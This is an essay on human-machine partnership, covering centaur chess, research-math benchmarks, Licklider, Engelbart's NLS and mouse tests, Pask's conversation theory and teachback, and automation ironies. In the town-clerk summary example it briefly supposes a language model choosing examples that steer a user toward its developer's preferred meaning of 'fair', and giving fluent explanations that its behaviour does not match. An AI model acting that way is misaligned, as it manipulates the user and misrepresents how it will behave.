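Writers disagree about when the partnership stopped working. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who gave it "barely a decade" in chess and at most a year in the board game Go. A decade from León would end in 2008, but the teams of 2014 may still have had a small lead. The evidence better fits a date between 2014 and the early 2020s, though nobody has run the direct comparison since. Counting from León, the interim in chess therefore lasted at least ten years and perhaps more than twenty. That is not far from Licklider's fifteen,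 but it began 33 years later than he expected.

Chess supports the order he predicted. It also shows that people can strengthen a human-machine team for years after machines surpass them, since Cramton and Stephen won eight years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

### Research mathematics in 2026

A commenter on avturchin's post doubted that results from games with limited options and complete information generalize to everything people do. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had generalized freely from chess when it favored human-machine teams. Both have a point, and mathematics is a good next case because mathematicians have no fixed list of legal moves.

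When Licklider conceded the distant future to machines, one of his examples was a program that proved plane geometry theorems at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar errors. The comparable test today is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. When the set appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026, that it then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

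The two scores come from slightly different tests. The original set had 50 problems and the corrected one has 43, after a revision that dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Still, the corrections cannot account for a rise from 5 percent to nearly 98. The result is good evidence that machines can now solve very hard problems that somebody else has stated. It is much weaker evidence about whether people add anything to the pair, because the benchmark does not compare the model alone with the same model and a mathematician.

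Mathematicians may also contribute by choosing the problems. Licklider quoted Henri Poincaré's remark that the real question is "What is the question?", and one of the two main aims of symbiosis was to get computers to help formulate questions. FrontierMath does not measure this ability because Epoch supplies the questions, so even a score of 100 percent would not show whether a model could find a problem worth a year's work.

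### Who keeps the authority to set goals

In chess, people kept this authority after they had nearly stopped affecting the results. The people who run the correspondence federation permit engines, while those who run playing sites normally try to detect and stop them. By 2025, about 98 percent of games in many correspondence tournaments were draws. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) announced a trial of a new scoring system by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist, that gives more points for some draws than for others. The players will have to pursue a new aim, which Rutar and the organizers chose.

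Chess is an easy case, since an engine only proposes moves and cannot influence the rules. People can also lose authority to a machine that performs worse than they do. For example, a housing office might rank applicants by a simple formula and later forbid its staff to overrule it, even though they may judge the cases better.

Authority therefore depends on rules and institutions as well as on ability. Even if Licklider was right that machines will one day do most of the thinking, people might still set the goals. Showing otherwise would require a separate argument for why people would give up that role or be unable to keep it, which his paper does not provide.

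## What the first augmentation systems showed

Licklider forecast a productive partnership between people and computers, assuming that a computer would improve its user's thinking. He admitted that this might need justification, and he offered a small study of himself.

### Licklider's study of his own working hours

Licklider had looked for a time-and-motion study of scientific or technical work, like those engineers made of manual jobs, but found nothing comparable. So in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to keep track of what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He soon noticed that the main thing he did was keep records. A full log would have had to include the logging itself, so he settled for a rougher one.

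J. C. R. Licklider spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He spent much more time finding information than digesting it. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against background noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. It took him several hours of calculation to make the figures comparable, and then a few seconds to see what he needed to know.

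Licklider was the only subject of his study and said he knew the sampling was inadequate. He hoped his pattern was not typical but feared it was. Later writers were less careful. *Douglas Carl Engelbart* (Barnes, 1997) quotes two historians who say Licklider believed that researchers typically spend only 15 percent of their time thinking.

Even if the 85 percent figure is right, it limits how much time a computer could save. If the computer does the preparation k times as fast, the whole job goes 1/(0.15 + 0.85/k) times as fast. Halving the preparation time makes the job about 1.7 times as fast, and eliminating it makes the job between six and seven times as fast. The real gain could be smaller, because some of the preparation may itself be thinking. Someone who spends an afternoon converting six sets of data may learn which of them to distrust. The gain could also be larger, because a log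 of hours leaves out the problems Licklider avoided, and he wrote that clerical feasibility decided, to an embarrassing extent, which problems he attempted.

### A pencil tied to a brick

Engelbart tied his pencil to a brick to explore his idea that tools for handling symbols shape language and thought. He didn't have a much better writing tool to test, so he found it simpler to make an existing one worse. He supposed that brains like ours might have evolved in a world where even the neatest possible pencil was as hard to handle as a brick. His group compared writing with the brick to typing and ordinary handwriting.

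Writing with a pencil tied to a brick was slower and less precise. Writing faster meant writing larger, and writing the same passage twice tired an untrained arm. Engelbart inferred that a civilization with only such pencils would have kept different records of its commerce and government, and so developed a different social structure. He also thought people would have been less willing to do calculations or write out long, careful arguments.

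The inference is plausible, but the test supports only its first step. It showed that a bad tool makes writing slow and tiring, which was not in dispute, while the hypothesis was about how language and thought develop over generations. The test also doesn't show how much a better tool would help. A brick tied to the pencil slows the writer's hand, but with an ordinary pencil she may already be limited by how fast she thinks of what to write, and a faster tool would then help much less than the brick hurts. Engelbart assumed the hypothesis only "for the sake of discussion".

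### What a user could do with NLS

Engelbart's group at the Stanford Research Institute then began building better tools. Licklider, by then at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), arranged funding in 1963, and Robert Taylor found more at NASA. The group called the result NLS, for oN-Line System.

By 1968, NLS had twelve display consoles sharing one computer, according to *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968). Ten were normally in the research staff's offices. A user could type on a standard keyboard, or keep one hand on a mouse and the other on a handset with five keys. Combinations of these keys gave 31 codes, enough for the alphabet and a few extra signs.

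NLS stored text as an outline of numbered statements. A user with a long report could display only the top-level statements, cut to one line each, as something like a table of contents, then point at a heading to open the passage beneath it. To find a half-remembered remark, she could ask for only the statements in which "memory" came within four words of "allocation". She could also name a statement, refer to it from anywhere else, and jump to it later. To delete a word, she typed D and W, pointed at the word and pressed a key to confirm. Engelbart and English reported that skilled users changed their view of a file several times in as many seconds.

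The computer had almost no agency in any of this. Engelbart and English described the exchange of commands and responses as a "master-slave" dialogue. They thought a question-answering service would greatly help in studying files, but NLS did not have one. Unlike Pask's adaptive machines, NLS also did not adjust itself to its user.

On 9 December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated NLS at a computer conference in San Francisco. He sat at a console on stage, with his display projected on a 20-foot screen, while the computer ran about 30 miles away at the institute. He called up files, collapsed them into one-line headings and expanded them again with a click, and displayed a diagram of the links between documents. Then a colleague at the laboratory appeared on the screen by video. The two could see each other and the same document as they discussed the project.

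Engelbart had spent most of his grant on projectors and microwave links for the demonstration, so a failure would have left the project in financial trouble. The demonstration worked and excited the audience. It was evidence that such a system was feasible, at a time when most people still used computers by handing over punched cards. But the people on both ends of the link had helped build the system, so the demonstration could not show how well newcomers could use it.

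### Bootstrapping

The group used its own tools to improve those tools, a method Engelbart called bootstrapping. The researchers were also the subjects of the experiment, and they aimed to do all their planning, programming and writing in NLS.

A programmer who kept needing a command that NLS lacked could describe it in a special language, editing the description in NLS like any other text. A translating program then turned the description into a working version of the system that responded to the new command. The description could also serve as the manual. If the command needed a basic operation that nobody had programmed yet, the programmer had to write that too, but could do so in NLS with the same tools. Each improvement might therefore make the next one easier, a small working example of the self-reinforcing cycle Engelbart had imagined in 1962.

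Bootstrapping helps design because people who depend on a tool all day notice its faults, and here they could also fix them. It is a much weaker way to find out whether the tool helps, because the same people built, used and judged the system. Engelbart and English wrote that their experience had "well established" the value of structured text. They also found it fairly universal that readers disliked explicitly structured documents at first and later came to prefer them. That could mean the format is better, or just that people get used to what they read every day.

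The choice of subjects also limits how far the results apply. Engelbart and English acknowledged that the system would reflect the needs of a team developing computer systems, and hoped only that others could adapt it to different work. A lawyer or a diplomat might gain little from tools that programmers had designed for programming.

In 1988 Engelbart explained that bootstrapping was meant to let people and technology evolve together in balance. He thought technology had upset that balance by changing too fast. As in his original framework, people made the changes on both the human and the technical side.

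### The mouse and its rivals

The group ran one proper comparative experiment. In *Display-Selection Techniques for Text Manipulation* (1967), William English, Engelbart and M. L. Berman compared ways of selecting text on a screen: the mouse, a light pen held up to the display, a joystick in two modes, a pivoting arm called the Grafacon, and a lever pushed with the knee.

Each trial imitated an interruption in typing. A pattern of x's appeared at a random place on the screen, and the subject struck the space bar, moved the same hand to the device, guided a mark to the middle of the pattern and pressed a switch. Eight subjects who already knew the system practiced for about two minutes with each device and then selected 32 single characters and 32 "words" of five x's. Later they went through the devices again in reverse order. Three other subjects, who had never used the system or the devices,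 got no practice period and selected 80 characters with each device.

The computer measured the time per selection, and English also calculated a time that included a penalty for errors. Correcting an error took about 30 percent as long as a selection, so an average time T and an error rate e gave a penalized time of T(1 + 0.3e).

| | Experienced subjects | Inexperienced subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Fastest and most accurate | Slower than the knee control and light pen |
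| Light pen | Slower and less accurate than the mouse | Faster than the mouse |
| Knee control | Only a few check tests, in which it did worse than the mouse and light pen | Fastest |
| Joystick | Slowest and least accurate | Slowest and least accurate |

The knee control did well with beginners largely because it let them keep their hands on the keyboard. Its advantage shrank when English subtracted the time it took to reach for the other devices. The light pen needed little explanation, since people naturally point at what they want, but holding it in the air was tiring.

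The test had only eleven subjects, and some of the experienced ones had often used these devices before, in the laboratory that invented the mouse. Some devices also had avoidable faults. The light pen had a clumsy holder, and English blamed the joystick's poor results in one mode partly on the software. He warned against applying the results to whole classes of device and thought it unrealistic to expect "a flat statement that one device is better than another". A year later, Engelbart and English reported that the tests had shown the mouse to be better than a light pen or a joystick, but they limited this claim to their own interaction techniques. Card, English and Burr (1978) also wrote that the mouse had been the fastest device in the test.

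The reversal between beginners and experienced users is more interesting than the mouse coming first because, if it is real, an experimenter who tests people on their first day with a tool may recommend the wrong one. English concluded that nobody should judge such devices by their appeal to inexperienced users.

He also recognized that fast selection mattered only as part of larger tasks, and that the group's work should be judged by how much it improved "higher-level performance", which the experiment did not measure.

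### Licklider and Taylor on shared models

The nearest thing to a measurement of higher-level performance came from a meeting described in Licklider and Taylor's "The Computer as a Communication Device" (1968), reprinted in Digital Systems Research Center's *In Memoriam* (1990). The paper defines communication as "cooperative modeling", in which people build, maintain and use a model together. Everyone at a project meeting has a mental model of the project, including its goals and progress. But a mental model is hard to study because it keeps changing and only its owner can inspect it. It also reflects its owner's hopes more than reason. People can point at and correct a sketch or outline that everyone can see, and Licklider and Taylor thought a computer would be much better for this because its models can run and change.

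For example, two engineers may agree that a new bridge will be "ready by spring" when one means the structure and the other means the opening ceremony. They could talk for an hour without noticing the disagreement. If they both entered their dates in a shared on-screen schedule, they would probably find it in a minute.

Licklider's later paper with Taylor treated the computer mainly as a medium between people, whereas in his 1960 paper it worked with one person on a problem. But Licklider and Taylor also imagined a program called OLIVER that would handle minor matters on its user's behalf and develop its own habits by learning from experience. It would know whom she respected and what she would do for different people. Nobody had built one. An OLIVER would have had far more agency than NLS, and it could have influenced its user as well as served her by deciding what to withhold from her.

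Licklider and Taylor's evidence was a progress review that Engelbart had organized. The participants sat around six monitors, presented outlines from the computer's files and called up details as questions arose. Licklider and Taylor said the group did in two days what "normally might have taken a week", but they did not explain how they arrived at that estimate. Both had helped to fund Engelbart's work, so they were not neutral judges. The participants had also prepared outlines and kept their work in shared files from the start of the project, and good preparation shortens meetings even without a computer.

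Licklider and Taylor predicted that people would soon communicate better through a machine than face to face. The meeting could not test this, because everyone was in the same room. Their cost estimate also depended on an unmeasured gain. They reasoned that a computer link costing $16 an hour would pay for itself if it doubled the effectiveness of someone who earned $16 an hour.

In a fair test, comparable teams would have worked on the same complicated problem, some with NLS and some with paper and telephones, and outsiders would have judged the solutions without knowing which team produced them. Engelbart's group did not run such a test. It would have been hard, since the most skilled NLS users were its developers and teaching another team would have taken time. A better result from the NLS teams would have shown a gain, but not how much of it came from the computer, because in Engelbart's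 theory the trained person, the methods and the machine worked as one H-LAM/T system.

### Why NLS lost ground

NLS kept growing for several years after the demonstration. In 1969 the laboratory became the second site on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. About five years later its electronic journal, where researchers published notes and commented on each other's work, held some 20,000 items. People evidently found it worth using, although Barnes reports that the commercial computer industry had thought Engelbart's approach impractical.

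Learning to use NLS took effort. Engelbart and English said that the handset became worthwhile after about five hours of practice, but users also had to learn a large vocabulary of commands. They thought this was unavoidable because significant augmentation would need a broad and sophisticated control language. This was a handicap because, as the mouse experiment suggests, a system designed for practiced users may look worse than a simpler one to somebody trying both for the first time.

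The builders had a harder time than ordinary users. NLS changed every six to eight months as the group tried to keep up with new hardware and software. The staff had to keep learning new roles and ways of working while observing themselves as subjects. Engelbart brought in psychologists and sociologists, who found that people who had resisted learning the system became equally unwilling to give it up. This suggests the training was worthwhile for those who finished it, but they may just have been reluctant to change again. Barnes says these pressures led several team members to leave for Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center.

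ARPA eventually stopped funding the project. The staff fell from about 35 to a dozen, and then Engelbart was left alone with the software. According to Barnes, the company Tymshare acquired the commercial rights in 1978. Tymshare sold the system as Augment, and the US Air Force used it. But Augment ran on large computers and lost business as personal computers spread in the 1980s.

This failure is poor evidence against augmentation, since a system can lose its funding or its market and still help its users think. The later success of the mouse and on-screen editing is also poor evidence for Engelbart's larger claim, because most buyers of personal computers got some of his artifacts without the methods and training he had designed for them. In 1988 he said it had been exciting to see "bits and pieces" of NLS appear commercially, but that many of its central ideas, including tools for whole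 teams, had only recently gained recognition.

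## Conversation theory: mutual adaptation in theory and in machines

Engelbart's researchers were part of the system they were studying, which weakened their evidence. In the 1970s some cyberneticians argued that every observer is to some degree part of the system they observe, and that a theory of people and machines should therefore include the observer. One of these cyberneticians, Gordon Pask, developed a theory of how two participants come to understand each other. He had also been building machines that adapted to their users since 1953.

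### The observer joins the system

Scott (2004), in *Second-order cybernetics*, dates the new approach to 1974, when Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born cybernetician at the University of Illinois, distinguished the cybernetics of observed systems from the cybernetics of observing systems. He called these first-order and second-order cybernetics.

Scientists usually try to keep the observer's properties out of a description, but von Foerster (1979) argued in *Cybernetics of Cybernetics* that nobody could describe anything without them. In his example, when Mr. X calls a painting obscene, we learn a lot about Mr. X but very little about the painting.

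An engineer doing first-order cybernetics asks whether the thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees. A second-order cyberneticist would also study the person who chose 20. He might find that after a year in a steady room she has come to feel cold at 18, so living with the thermostat she set has changed what she wants from it.

Von Foerster credited Pask with a similar distinction about purpose. The observer decides the system's purpose in a first-order analysis and his own purpose in a second-order analysis. Von Foerster concluded that if people don't set their own purpose, somebody else will set it for them, and they can then excuse themselves by saying they only obeyed orders. He was defending people's autonomy, and his argument gives no reason to let machines choose goals. Later, in *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (1991), he said that an independent onlooker can tell others "Thou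 shalt", while someone who takes part can only tell himself "I shall".

Von Foerster went too far when he called objectivity nonsense. Two people who disagree about whether a painting is obscene can still agree that it measures 60 centimeters wide. Second-order cybernetics was also less of a break with earlier work than its name suggests. Principia Cybernetica's *Second-Order Cybernetics* points out that Ashby and other founders already accepted that a model depends partly on the modeler, and that von Foerster and Pask had worked on the earlier cybernetics. In practice, though, the approach means that anyone designing a machine that adapts to people can't treat the user's wishes as a fixed target.

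### Musicolour and SAKI

Pask and Robin McKinnon-Wood, a physicist he had met at Cambridge, built Musicolour, a light show that responded to live music. According to Bird and Di Paolo's *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, a microphone fed the sound to as many as eight filters, each sensitive to a different feature, such as a range of pitch or the rhythm. When a filter's output rose above a threshold, the machine projected a pattern of light. But the threshold moved toward the average of the recent input, so a musician who stayed in one range soon got no response. The machine then changed the filter's setting, favoring values it had not used lately.

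The machine and the performer each changed what the other did next. The machine had no fixed pairing of sounds with lights, so a pianist could gradually train it to respond to high notes with a pattern she liked. When it stopped responding, she had to play something else. Pangaro (2017), in *Questions for conversation theory or conversation theory in one hour*, says that the machine would "get bored" after 10 or 15 seconds, though the boredom was only a moving threshold.

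Pask reported that performers came to think of Musicolour as an extension of themselves, but he described his own studies of it as "rough and ready". In a small London club the dancers took part, but in a ballroom for several thousand people they had too much else to look at, and Musicolour became "another fancy lighting effect". Pask and McKinnon-Wood shelved it in 1957.

By then they were working on SAKI, the self-adaptive keyboard instructor, which trained people to use a card punch with twelve keys. The operator saw four lines of 24 characters to punch, and lights showed which keys to press. At first the lights were bright and the pace was slow. SAKI stored the speed of each correct response as an electric charge, which gave it a rough model of how well the operator knew each character. It then repeated her slowest line. For characters she knew well, it dimmed the lights and allowed less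 time.

In a prototype, Pask had adjusted the difficulty of a whole line at once, and the operator's performance oscillated as the task became alternately too hard and too easy. Wiener had described this kind of overshoot in feedback systems. Pask fixed it by adjusting the difficulty of each character separately. The design lasted, and almost four decades later *Does interactivity require multimedia?* (Horwood, 1993) still described SAKI as a touch-typing tutor.

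SAKI adapted its teaching to each operator, but the operator had no influence on the goal, which its designers had set as fast, accurate punching. Musicolour's goal was more open, because nobody had specified what a good performance would look or sound like. Haque (2007) credits Pask with bringing "underspecified goals" into architecture in the 1960s, when Pask worked with the architect Cedric Price on the Fun Palace project. Even so, Pask had built a preference for variety into Musicolour, and a pianist who wanted the same blue light for ten minutes could not change it.

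### How a conversation works

Pask developed conversation theory from these machines and the teaching systems that followed, and published it in long, difficult books, including *Conversation Theory* (1976). Pangaro, who worked with Pask's ideas for decades, gives a simplified version. A participant has a goal, which may be vague. Some shared context and language let the participants begin an exchange, which may lead to agreement, and agreement may lead to action. For this to be a conversation and not just an exchange of messages, something must also change for at least one of them, such as a concept or an intention.

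In conversation theory, the participants are what Pask called psychological individuals, coherent sets of ideas that can each sustain one side of a conversation. He distinguished them from mechanical individuals, the bodies or machines that carry them. One body can carry two psychological individuals, as when a student argues both sides of a question, and several bodies can share one, as when a committee has a settled position. Pask relied on this distinction when he designed teaching devices through which, as he put it, the student "talks to himself".

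The distinction matters for claims about computers as partners. In the 1970s, Pask made a drawing of a conversation between a designer and a computer for Nicholas Negroponte's Architecture Machine Group at MIT, and labeled each of them a "physically localised processor". Pangaro finds a broad symmetry between the two in the drawing, and calls the proposal more audacious than Licklider's or Engelbart's. But the label means only that the brain and the computer can each carry a participant. Whether a particular computer carries one depends on how it performs in the conversation.

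A conversation takes place on several levels. Suppose Ann is teaching Ben to draw a circle:

- **Doing.** Ann draws a circle with a compass, and Ben tries it.
- **Explaining.** They discuss why it works. One leg stays put and the other keeps its distance, so every point on the line is equally far from the center.
- **Discussing goals.** They ask why Ben wants a circle. If he is marking out a flower bed, a peg and a string will do.

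The names of the levels vary. The Wabash Center lists natural language for general discussion, an object language for the subject matter, and a metalanguage for talking about learning.

Pask represented what a participant knows as an entailment mesh, a network of topics that can each be derived from others. Ann derives the topic *circle* from *compass* and *plane*. The links also run the other way, since someone who knows what circles and planes are could work out what a compass has to do. Ben may instead derive *circle* from *point* and *equal distance*.

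At first, Ann can produce the circle, T, only from topics P and Q, and Ben can produce it only from topics R and S. They reach what Pask called an agreement over an understanding when each can also follow the other's derivation. They then share a topic, T*, which either can produce from P* and Q* or from R* and S*, where the asterisks mark the shared part. Ann's own concept of a circle still includes experiences that Ben has never had.

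*Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) discusses meshes as a way for people and AI agents to share knowledge, but notes that their mutual links capture direction and causation poorly. A mesh that Pask made for diseases of the thyroid, described in the reference page *Conversation Theory (Gordon Pask)*, illustrates the problem. Students change a value such as iodine intake and study the effects, but some effects go only one way. A lack of iodine can enlarge the thyroid, but an enlarged thyroid doesn't reduce iodine intake.

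The participants test their agreement by teachback. The learner explains the topic in her own way and shows how she derived it from other topics, and the teacher checks both. Pask counted a topic as understood only if the learner could do both, so a nod or a correct answer was not enough. This test makes agreement in his theory more demanding than the common ground that researchers on teamwork describe.

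### Serialists and holists

When Pask's teaching systems required this kind of understanding, he found that students split into two types. Serialists worked on one topic at a time and moved on only when they were certain of it. Holists pursued several goals at once and collected information from many topics.

In 1972 Pask and Bernard Scott published experiments in which students learned to classify invented animals called Clobbits and Gandlemullers. A serialist might ask which kind of Gandlemuller has no "sprongs", while a holist would compare whole groups. Some holists also invented facts. One decided that the species discovered first were the gentle ones and used this to remember real differences, although the material didn't mention discovery or temperament.

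The experimenters classified each student by learning strategy, then taught her from a programmed text that followed either that strategy or the opposite one. Pask (1976) summarized the early results in *Styles and Strategies of Learning*. After about an hour and a half of instruction, matched students averaged 29.5 out of 30 on the test and mismatched students averaged 13.7. Each group had fewer than ten students.

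Pask repeated the experiment with 62 students from two polytechnics, each of whom worked for 20 to 24 hours in sessions spread over several weeks. He added real subjects, including the operon, a group of genes that a cell switches on and off together. The students were now free to use less extreme versions of the two strategies. These are some of their average percentage scores on later tests:

| Subject and type of learner | Matched text | Mismatched text |
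|---|---|---|
| Gandlemullers, serialist-like | 90.9 | 33.0 |
| Gandlemullers, holist-like | 91.0 | 45.6 |
| Operon, serialist-like | 92.0 | 35.3 |
| Operon, holist-like | 92.9 | 38.8 |
| Probabilistic inference, serialist-like | 98.0 | 32.8 |
| Probabilistic inference, holist-like | 93.7 | 43.0 |

These differences are suspiciously large. The two scores in the first row are almost nine standard deviations apart, and a difference of one is impressive in this field. Perhaps the mismatched texts were arranged so badly for those students that they were nearly useless, which is rare for ordinary lessons. Pask's own company also designed the texts, ran the sessions, scored the tests and excluded the few students who did not adopt any strategy.

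Later research has given little support to the general idea of matching. In 2008 the psychologist Harold Pashler and three colleagues reviewed the literature on learning styles. They looked for studies that sorted learners by style, assigned them at random to different teaching methods and gave them all the same test. The results would support matching only if the best method for one group was not the best for the other. They found very few such studies, and several of those contradicted the matching hypothesis. Pask's scores do show this pattern, but his groups were small, and he balanced them by alternation instead of assigning students at random. His results justify repeating the experiment with independent testers, but not sorting a school's pupils into serialists and holists.

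The results for teachback don't depend on learning styles. Each student did effective teachback on one subject and a dummy version on another. The dummy version followed a similar routine, but students could give correct answers instead of explanations. When Pask tested the students again later, their average scores were 84 to 116 percent of their earlier ones after effective teachback, and 38 to 71 percent after the dummy version.

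He found something similar with INTUITION, a computer-based teaching system that he tried in schools. Eleven students who had to explain each topic averaged 96.5 on a written test, while ten who only had to answer multiple-choice questions averaged 67.7. The students who explained also took about nine minutes per topic instead of twelve. These groups were small too, and explaining aloud is good practice for a test that asks for explanations, so the scores may overstate the gain. But the comparison with dummy teachback suggests that the benefit came from having to explain and not just from the extra conversation.

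### Agreeing on "a fair summary"

Teachback could also show whether a person and a language model mean the same thing by a word. Suppose a town clerk gives a model forty letters about a plan to close an old bridge to cars. Thirty-one oppose the plan, eight favor it, and one, from an engineer, warns that the bridge's supports are cracking. The clerk asks for a fair summary.

The model writes two versions. Version A gives both sides equal space. Version B is shorter, gives each side space in proportion to its letters, and puts the opponents first. The clerk picks B.

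Developers often train models on choices like this one. In a common method, they fit a score r to each answer so that the probability of a person choosing B over A is 1/(1 + e^−(r_B − r_A)). If B scores one point higher, for example, people should choose it about 73 percent of the time. The clerk's choice raises B's score relative to A's. But the two versions differ in three ways, and any one or combination of these could explain her choice. Developers can't tell from her click which of the seven possible reasons is right.

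With teachback, the model would first explain that it takes "fair" to mean giving each view space in proportion to the number of letters, and show how it would count the letters and divide up the lines. The clerk agrees. The model then applies the rule to the engineer, who wrote one letter in forty and would get ten words of a 400-word summary. The clerk sees that this would leave too little space for the most important letter.

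She now thinks the rule should give opinions space according to how many people hold them, but give factual warnings space according to how much they matter to the decision. The model explains this back to her and derives a new procedure, in which it separates opinions from factual claims, reports how many people hold each opinion, and states who made each important claim and whether anyone has checked it.

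The clerk then does teachback in the other direction by predicting how the model will handle a new letter, in which a shopkeeper says the closure will halve his trade. She expects the model to class this as an opinion, but it treats it as an unchecked factual claim. They settle that case as well. Finally, they test the agreement on a different set of letters. The clerk lists what a fair summary must contain before she reads the model's attempt.

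The original choice would have taught the model that the clerk likes proportional space, a rule she rejected a few minutes later. If both versions had buried the engineer's warning, comparing them could not have revealed the problem. Ordinary preference feedback might have caught it eventually, if a third version had given the warning more room. But the feedback would have recorded only that the clerk preferred that version, not why, so a designer could not easily tell how she would judge the shopkeeper's letter.

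Teachback has a risk that a simple click does not. The model's example changed what the clerk meant by "fair", and a model could choose examples that lead her to whatever meaning its developer prefers. Because the derivation is explicit, she can at least see which case changed her mind and ask for others.

Some of this is possible without treating the model as a participant. *Co-Disclosing the Computer* (2026) borrows the philosopher Donald Schön's idea of a "reflective conversation", in which a designer makes a move and then sees how the situation "talks back". The paper uses the phrase as a metaphor, partly to avoid treating language models as people. On this view, the clerk learns from a draft as an architect learns from a sketch. Teachback also requires the model's explanation to match what it does with the next letter.

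### Is training a second-order process?

Two recent papers classify the training of neural networks in opposite ways. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) calls much of today's reinforcement learning first-order cybernetics, comparing it to a thermostat because people or other models evaluate the outputs and push them toward a desired state. *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (2025) treats a network that updates its weights in response to errors as an example of second-order cybernetics, because the network reconfigures itself.

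Von Foerster's distinction supports *Measuring the Machine*. A network in training changes its own parameters, but Ashby's homeostat also changed its own settings until its needles were steady. In both cases, someone outside the system had decided what would count as success. If changing its own settings were enough to make a system second-order, cybernetics would have been second-order from the beginning, and the term would lose most of its use.

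If the people who rate a model's outputs also use it every day, it may gradually change what they regard as a good answer, and their next ratings will reflect that. The training rule is still like a thermostat's, but the larger system now includes observers who change along with what they observe. *Measuring the Machine* makes this point when it describes AI and its users as shaping each other. To account for this, preference training would need some record of how the raters' standards shift, which a list of choices between answers doesn't provide.

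### Practical difficulties and fluent explanations

Conversation theory is hard to use, partly because it is hard to understand. Bird and Di Paolo report that even its adherents admit this. Scott, who helped develop it, called some of Pask's writing "esoteric, pedantic, obscurantist". Outsiders have done little to test it, and Learning Discourses' *Conversation Theory* finds that the few published commentaries are mostly complimentary.

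Pask's methods also took a lot of work. Somebody had to map a subject's topics and their links before anyone could study it. In the schools, students spent 18 to 26 hours learning probability theory with INTUITION, and a session could stop only at certain points. If the school bell rang at another time, the researchers often had to throw away the record. Of the 56 students who used the system, Pask gave summary results under its full conditions for only eleven, all at one grammar school with a more flexible timetable.

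Language models remove some of these obstacles. A model can discuss a subject that nobody has mapped in advance and prompt the user to explain it at any hour. According to *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), the user was trying to learn or understand something in 70 percent of 250,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The analysis labels what each user wanted to learn and how Claude taught it, but those labels can't show whether the user could explain the topic afterwards.

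A more serious objection is that somebody can explain a thing fluently without understanding it. Pask knew this from his students. A student might say that a termite nest is like an ant hill, and that an ant hill is like a city. Asked what an ant hill is, he may give an impressive answer about social insects, chemical signals and architecture. But if he can't say how an ant hill's organization applies to a city, he has no real analogy. Having to explain every topic exposes such gaps. Pask also required a derivation, to discourage the opposite fault of ignoring an analogy that holds. Some students learned how an electrical oscillator works and then studied mechanical ones from scratch, although they knew that the same equations govern both.

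Both requirements are weaker safeguards with a language model, which has been trained on countless explanations and derivations and can produce plausible ones for almost anything. It may explain the clerk's rule correctly and then bury the next engineer's letter in its summary. The better test is to give it new cases where the rule and its likely imitations lead to different summaries, and to check whether its summaries match what it said it would do. Passing would not prove that the model understands fairness as the clerk does, but it would give her evidence of how the model will behave, which may be enough when she has more letters to summarize.

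Pask also expected understanding to last, so his students had to explain the topics again after two weeks or more. A language model normally keeps the clerk's definition only in the text of their conversation, unless the system saves it or somebody trains the model on it. If the clerk opens a new conversation next month and the model goes back to counting letters, only she has learned anything by Pask's standard.

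## Field studies of automation as a team player

Pask's students had hours to find out whether they understood a topic, but the operators of a power plant or an airliner may have less than a minute to discover that their automatic equipment is not doing what they think it is. Researchers who studied such cases came to focus on explaining the misunderstanding itself.

### The pair as the unit of analysis

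In March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only that the system had sent the order to close. Wiener's railway signalman avoids this mistake because his indicator shows the actual position of the switch.

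An investigator could blame the operators for trusting the light or the designers for installing it. The psychologists Erik Hollnagel and David Woods wanted engineers to study how operators and machines fitted together. They proposed this approach, which they called cognitive systems engineering, in a 1983 paper that a journal republished in 1999. *Cognitive systems engineering* (Hollnagel and Woods, 1999) contrasts it with earlier research, which had worked mainly on the physical and physiological level and could establish whether an operator could reach a lever or read a dial. Hollnagel and Woods also wanted to know what the operator expected the machine to do and what its designers had expected of her.

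A joint cognitive system is the person and the machine analyzed as one unit that does cognitive work. At Three Mile Island, the indicator light worked as designed and the operators read it reasonably, so inspecting each separately might have found nothing wrong. Engelbart also treated a person and her tools as one unit in his H-LAM/T system, but he was designing something new, while Hollnagel and Woods wanted to explain why existing systems failed. Neither concept implies that the machine has its own goals or an equal say.

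### Fitts's list

Designers already had a simple way to divide work between people and machines. In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people and machines each did better. They judged people better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognizing patterns, improvising and using judgment. Machines, in their view, were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks and doing many things at once. Licklider's 1960 division of labor has the same form.

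Automating one task can change how well a person does the others. If a car takes over the steering and leaves the driver to watch the road, she may watch it less well than before, because steering was part of what kept her watching. Designers who expect a system to improve when each task goes to the person or machine that does it better assume that taking away one task leaves the person's other tasks as they were. Critics later called this assumption the substitution myth.

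Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. Fitts's list may be a reasonable first guess about what people and machines can each do, but it doesn't help a designer keep the operator skilled and motivated.

### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about chemical plants and other process industries. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one might expect. Designers who regard operators as unreliable try to eliminate them, but the designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble. Designers also leave operators whatever tasks they cannot work out how to automate. Licklider had noticed such leftover jobs in 1960, and Bainbridge explained why automation also makes people worse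 at them.

An experienced operator can change the output of a process by hand quickly and smoothly, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target, the same overshoot that Wiener described. Manual skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become a beginner again. He is also likely to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual.

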